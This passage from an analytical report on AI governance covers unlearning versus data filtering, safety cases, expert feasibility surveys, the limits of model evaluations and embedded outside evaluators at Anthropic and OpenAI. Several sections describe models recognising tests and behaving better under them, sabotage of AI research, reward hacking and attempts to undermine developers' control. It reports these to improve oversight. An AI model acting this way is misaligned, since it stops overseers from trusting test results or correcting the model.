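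The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a search engine could defeat filtering just as it can defeat unlearning. A company that already has a finished model would also have to retrain it from scratch to apply filtering.

Some newer methods fall between unlearning and filtering. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first applied ordinary unlearning, then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. The copy learns the unlearned model's behavior but little of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed without removing. In their tests, the copy resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% of the computation. That is still far more computation than a quick edit to an existing model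 takes.

The six or so experts who called unlearning "not feasible" have the best record of the three groups. They had objected that removed capabilities might be recoverable, and the methods available in 2024 failed the most important test. Any expert who meant that developers could never keep narrow knowledge out of a model looks less right after the 2025 results, at least for small models. However, the survey listed data curation separately, so the success of filtering doesn't make the votes on unlearning wrong.

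### Safety cases: writing one and proving one

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants to establish, the evidence is what it has observed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an example in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to write. It concerns a model that is too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks:

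| Part | Example | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Releasing the model won't raise the risk of serious cyberattacks to an unacceptable level | "Unacceptable" may be undefined |
| Argument | An attacker would need the model's help with certain tasks, and it can't do simpler versions of them | The list may omit a way of attacking |
| Evidence | The model fails the simpler tasks | The testers may not have got the best out of it |

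This argument stops working once models become good at the tasks, and the developer then has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests hiring people to try to get around the safeguards and measuring how much effort it takes. The developer would use that figure to estimate how many would-be attackers give up, and update the estimate after release. A company could include its KYC screening in such a safety case, but it would need the error rates that are missing so far.

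In October 2025, Anthropic published something close to a full safety case, a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic considered whether the model might act on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall level of risk but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. That is roughly how a safety case should work, because a critic can accept the conclusion and still identify the weak steps.

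Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to give the AI Office a similar report on each model that may pose systemic risks before they put it on the market. They must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe their safety margins and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company that meets these demands has produced most of what a safety case needs, though the Code doesn't require the strict layout of claim, argument and evidence.

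The main criticism of safety cases is that a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look strong. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. Experts in the 2024 survey warned that safety cases for AI could likewise become a "box-checking exercise". Some also expected companies to withhold important facts as proprietary information.

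AI developers don't have decades of operating records, as aviation does, and rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing. If a safeguard gets through n independent trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need 300 trials without a failure to support a claimed rate below 1%, and 30,000 for a rate below 1 in 10,000, all of which would have to resemble what real attackers do.

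Combining safeguards doesn't necessarily solve this. A filter and a monitoring system that each miss 1 attack in 10 will together miss 1 in 100 if their failures are independent. If the same trick fools both, they may still miss 1 in 10. A safety case that multiplies the two figures needs evidence that the failures are independent, which is harder to get than evidence about either safeguard alone.

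The five or so experts who voted "not feasible" were wrong about the measure as the paper's table described it, because companies could already tell a regulator in 2024 how they make high-stakes decisions. The experts were right if they meant that nobody could prove a powerful model safe to the standard people expect of an aircraft. A regulator who receives a safety case today should still treat it as an argument and look for flaws in it.

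## Whether evaluations were as ready as the votes implied

Experts may have overestimated the feasibility of measures that almost nobody called "not feasible". In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, 99% of experts considered pre-deployment risk assessments feasible, 98% third-party audits and 97% risk thresholds. If each expert voted once, only one or two doubted each measure. All three measures depend on tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and in 2024 there were good reasons to doubt those tests.

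The experts' comments were less confident than their votes. Some pointed out that auditors lack standard methods, and others that nobody can foresee every risk before a release. Pre-development risk assessments, which rely on forecasts, drew stronger criticism. According to the researchers' summary, the experts who discussed them agreed that the methods were not mature enough. That is almost the survey's definition of "not feasible", but the measure was not among the three that received the most "not feasible" votes. Few experts commented on feasibility, so the critics may have been a small minority. Some may also have preferred to rate the measure rather than answer "not feasible".

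Uuk and colleagues singled out eight of the 27 measures as priorities. Risk thresholds were one of them, but the researchers also listed thresholds among the subjects that need more technical research. A participant in their pilot wrote that audits are "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined". An audit therefore needs a threshold, and both are less useful if the tests used to measure risk are poor.

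### What another panel thought that autumn

A few weeks later, Schuett and colleagues asked the experts in their threshold survey how much they agreed that the limitations of existing model evaluations make it hard to set and evaluate capability thresholds. On the scale from −2 to 2, the average answer was 1.21, with 1.455 among people outside the private sector and 0.667 among people within it.

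Company staff may know of better tests that their employers haven't published. They may also want to defend the tests their employers use to justify releases. Both groups still agreed on balance that the limitations were a problem.

The gap between the sectors is reported to three decimal places, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 1.28. Schuett and colleagues report two sector averages for each of the five statements with notable differences, and all ten averages are consistent with group sizes of 12 people from the private sector and 33 from elsewhere. If those were the group sizes, the comparison covers fewer than half of the roughly 118 people who answered the statement. The researchers also picked out the largest gaps among 98 statements, which tends to exaggerate them.

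The threshold panel held both views at once, so the difference between the two surveys' panels isn't needed to explain the results. Its members agreed strongly that companies should check models against thresholds before deployment (1.46), and most strongly of all that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They supported checks before training much less strongly (0.46), when there is no model to test. An expert can reasonably want companies to run the best tests available and still think those tests are poor.

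### How an audit can miss the danger

The 2024 survey's description of third-party audits required only a judgement, or input to one, on a model's safety. An audit would fit that description even if the judgement was wrong. The survey described unlearning by its result, so the wording probably made audits look more mature than unlearning.

Suppose auditors examine 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Their test wrongly fails 9 of the 90 safe models. How much a pass is worth depends on how many of the dangerous models the test detects:

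| Dangerous models detected | Models that pass | Dangerous models among them | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 82 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 85 | 4 | 4.7% |
| 2 of 10 | 89 | 8 | 9.0% |

Without any audit, the chance would be 10%. The audit in the top row removes most of the danger, while the one in the bottom row removes almost none. All three audits are equally easy to do, and a company that passed any of them could publish the same certificate.

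Auditors can't calculate the detection rate from their results, because they don't know which models are dangerous. They could estimate it by trying to find a hidden flaw that another team has trained into a model. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Thresholds are also hard to apply when a model scores close to the limit. If a regulator bans models that score above 50% on a test of dangerous skills, a model that scores 45% may be safely below the limit, or it might have scored 60% with tools that the testers failed to give it. In the second case, even a sound halt procedure would not start, because the measured score is below the limit.

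### Tests that could not settle the question

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues calls the difference between test results and what happens in practice an "evaluation gap". According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the report warns that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk. It also describes doubts about whether present safeguards will work on more capable systems. It concludes that such gaps together "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim".

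Part of the trouble is that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to the report's press release (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*).

A model that recognises tests can look safer than its predecessor when it is actually worse. For example, an old model might misbehave in 6% of real cases and in 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers measure 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%. Its successor might misbehave in 10% of real cases and again in 1% of the tests it recognises, but recognise four-fifths of them. Testers then measure 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. Measured misbehaviour has fallen by almost half, although real misbehaviour has risen by two-thirds.

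Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive or sabotage their developers, could not rule out this kind of error when it assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The model misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But it mentioned far more often that it might be in a test, and once greeted the evaluators in its written reasoning, so Apollo was less confident that the improvement was real.

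Apollo's test of Argon's ability to sabotage AI research had a different limit. Argon did better than the human comparison group and scored close to the maximum, so the test couldn't measure how much more it could do. Apollo therefore also became less confident about where Argon's abilities end. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported more generally that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

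Tests of whether models could help people develop weapons have also been inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would give such help either, so the safeguards were a precaution.

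Similarly, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) after incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported the old rating, "very low", and that the change reflected uncertainty. A reader who sees only the new rating might think someone had measured an increase in risk.

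Testing can still be useful despite these results, because a test that finds a dangerous ability shows that the ability exists, even if the test is otherwise poor. It is much harder to interpret a test that finds nothing, which is the result a company needs before it can call a model safe.

### What outside evaluators can see

The experts who voted in 2024 were right that companies could arrange outside testing before release. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other things.

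However, testing a model shortly before release may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before they sell it. The risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use, which an auditor can't learn by testing the model. Apollo recommends embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company, and would like to be hired to do it, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

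Companies began to give independent evaluators more access in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

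*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six-member METR team, but can require it to redact some sensitive findings. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

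In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the field. The audits in the 2024 survey required much less access, so the missing standards aren't direct evidence against the 98%, but evaluators asked for more access because audits with less of it left out so much.

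Better access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Full publication would have let others check the reasoning but wouldn't have removed that uncertainty.

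A threshold would be hard to enforce, as one number from the study shows. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

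Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 2 and the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.15. The estimate would be below the limit, but there would be about a 42% chance that the true figure was above it. To be 95% sure that a company was below 2, the regulator would have to act at an estimate of about 1.75. A safety margin like this is one way to use an imprecise measurement, if the regulator knows how imprecise it is. Because the evidence had several plausible interpretations, nobody could be confident that 0.15 was the right standard error.

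### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work with the company. Their tasks show which parts of an evaluation are still unsettled.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
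| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI's researchers can find and correct problems |

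In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests. The review closely resembles another measure from the 2024 survey, outside assessment of a company's testing procedure, which 97% of experts considered feasible. The work has begun, so they were right that someone could do it. But OpenAI would have less need of the review if its tests were known to be reliable.

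Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

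That last right is valuable because it lets readers tell "we looked and found nothing" from "we couldn't look". Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding. In that case, an outside audit by a competent team would leave the main question open.

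### Whether to act on immature tests

People who agree that the tests are immature disagree about what governments should do. Some want to wait until the methods improve. A law that names particular tests could become outdated within months. Companies may also train their models to do well on whatever the law measures, which would make the measure less reliable (Goodhart's law). The experts in the threshold survey saw this as a real difficulty (1.20). If a government certifies models using a weak test, the public may trust them too much.

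Others reply that those who profit from delay can always demand better evidence. The tobacco industry pointed to inconclusive studies to delay laws against harms that researchers had already documented. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their internal reports predicted severe damage. Standards of evidence also differ between fields. Health officials often expect randomised trials, which are impossible for rare catastrophes, while economic policymakers routinely act on forecasts.

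The comparison with tobacco is limited because the evidence that smoking kills was already strong when the industry was casting doubt on it. The evidence on some of the worst AI risks is still partial, so someone who doubts that a particular test is useful may be right. This is a reason to be careful about which rules to adopt, but it doesn't show that waiting will produce better tests.

Waiting is particularly unlikely to help when companies hold the evidence. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep key information to themselves. Researchers outside a company can't compare its tests with what happens in use if they see neither. A government could require companies to report both, along with how long the testers had, what access they got and who paid them. It could also protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits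 when they study a model's safeguards by breaking through them. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates asked for such protection in an open letter.

A mandate can create the evidence that was missing when the government adopted it. After 20 releases, for example, researchers could check whether the models that did worst in tests also caused the most incidents. But this works only if the companies use comparable tests and report incidents in the same way, which a rule that merely requires "an audit" might not ensure.

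Voluntary cooperation has also produced evidence. OpenAI let in four assessors though no law required it to, and METR learned a good deal from access that companies chose to give. But the company decides how much access to allow, as Apollo's experience suggests, and one with something to hide would presumably allow less.

How mature a test needs to be depends on what a rule does with the result.

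| Rule | What has to work first | Main danger if the tests are poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies admit outside evaluators, who publish what they find and what they couldn't examine | Secure access and clear terms for redaction | Readers take a lack of findings as proof of safety |
| Companies run specified tests and publish the results | Tests that different teams can repeat | Companies train models to pass them |
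| Companies halt a release when a model crosses a threshold | A test that is accurate near the threshold | Dangerous models pass, or safe ones stay off the market |

The objections to acting early are strongest for the bottom row. A government could adopt the rule in the top row now, since its main purpose is to find out how good the tests are. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI show that this rule is practical. The government could add repeated tests later and set a date for replacing any that models have learned to recognise or on which they score near the maximum.

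A government may still want a binding threshold before the tests are accurate, because some mistakes would be irreversible. The rule should then state what happens when a test is inconclusive. In 2025, developers that couldn't rule out that their models would help with weapons added safeguards before releasing them. A regulator could make that response compulsory, and could require a company to delay the release if its safeguards are unproven too. Some harmless models would be released late as a result, but regulators could reduce these delays by paying for better tests.
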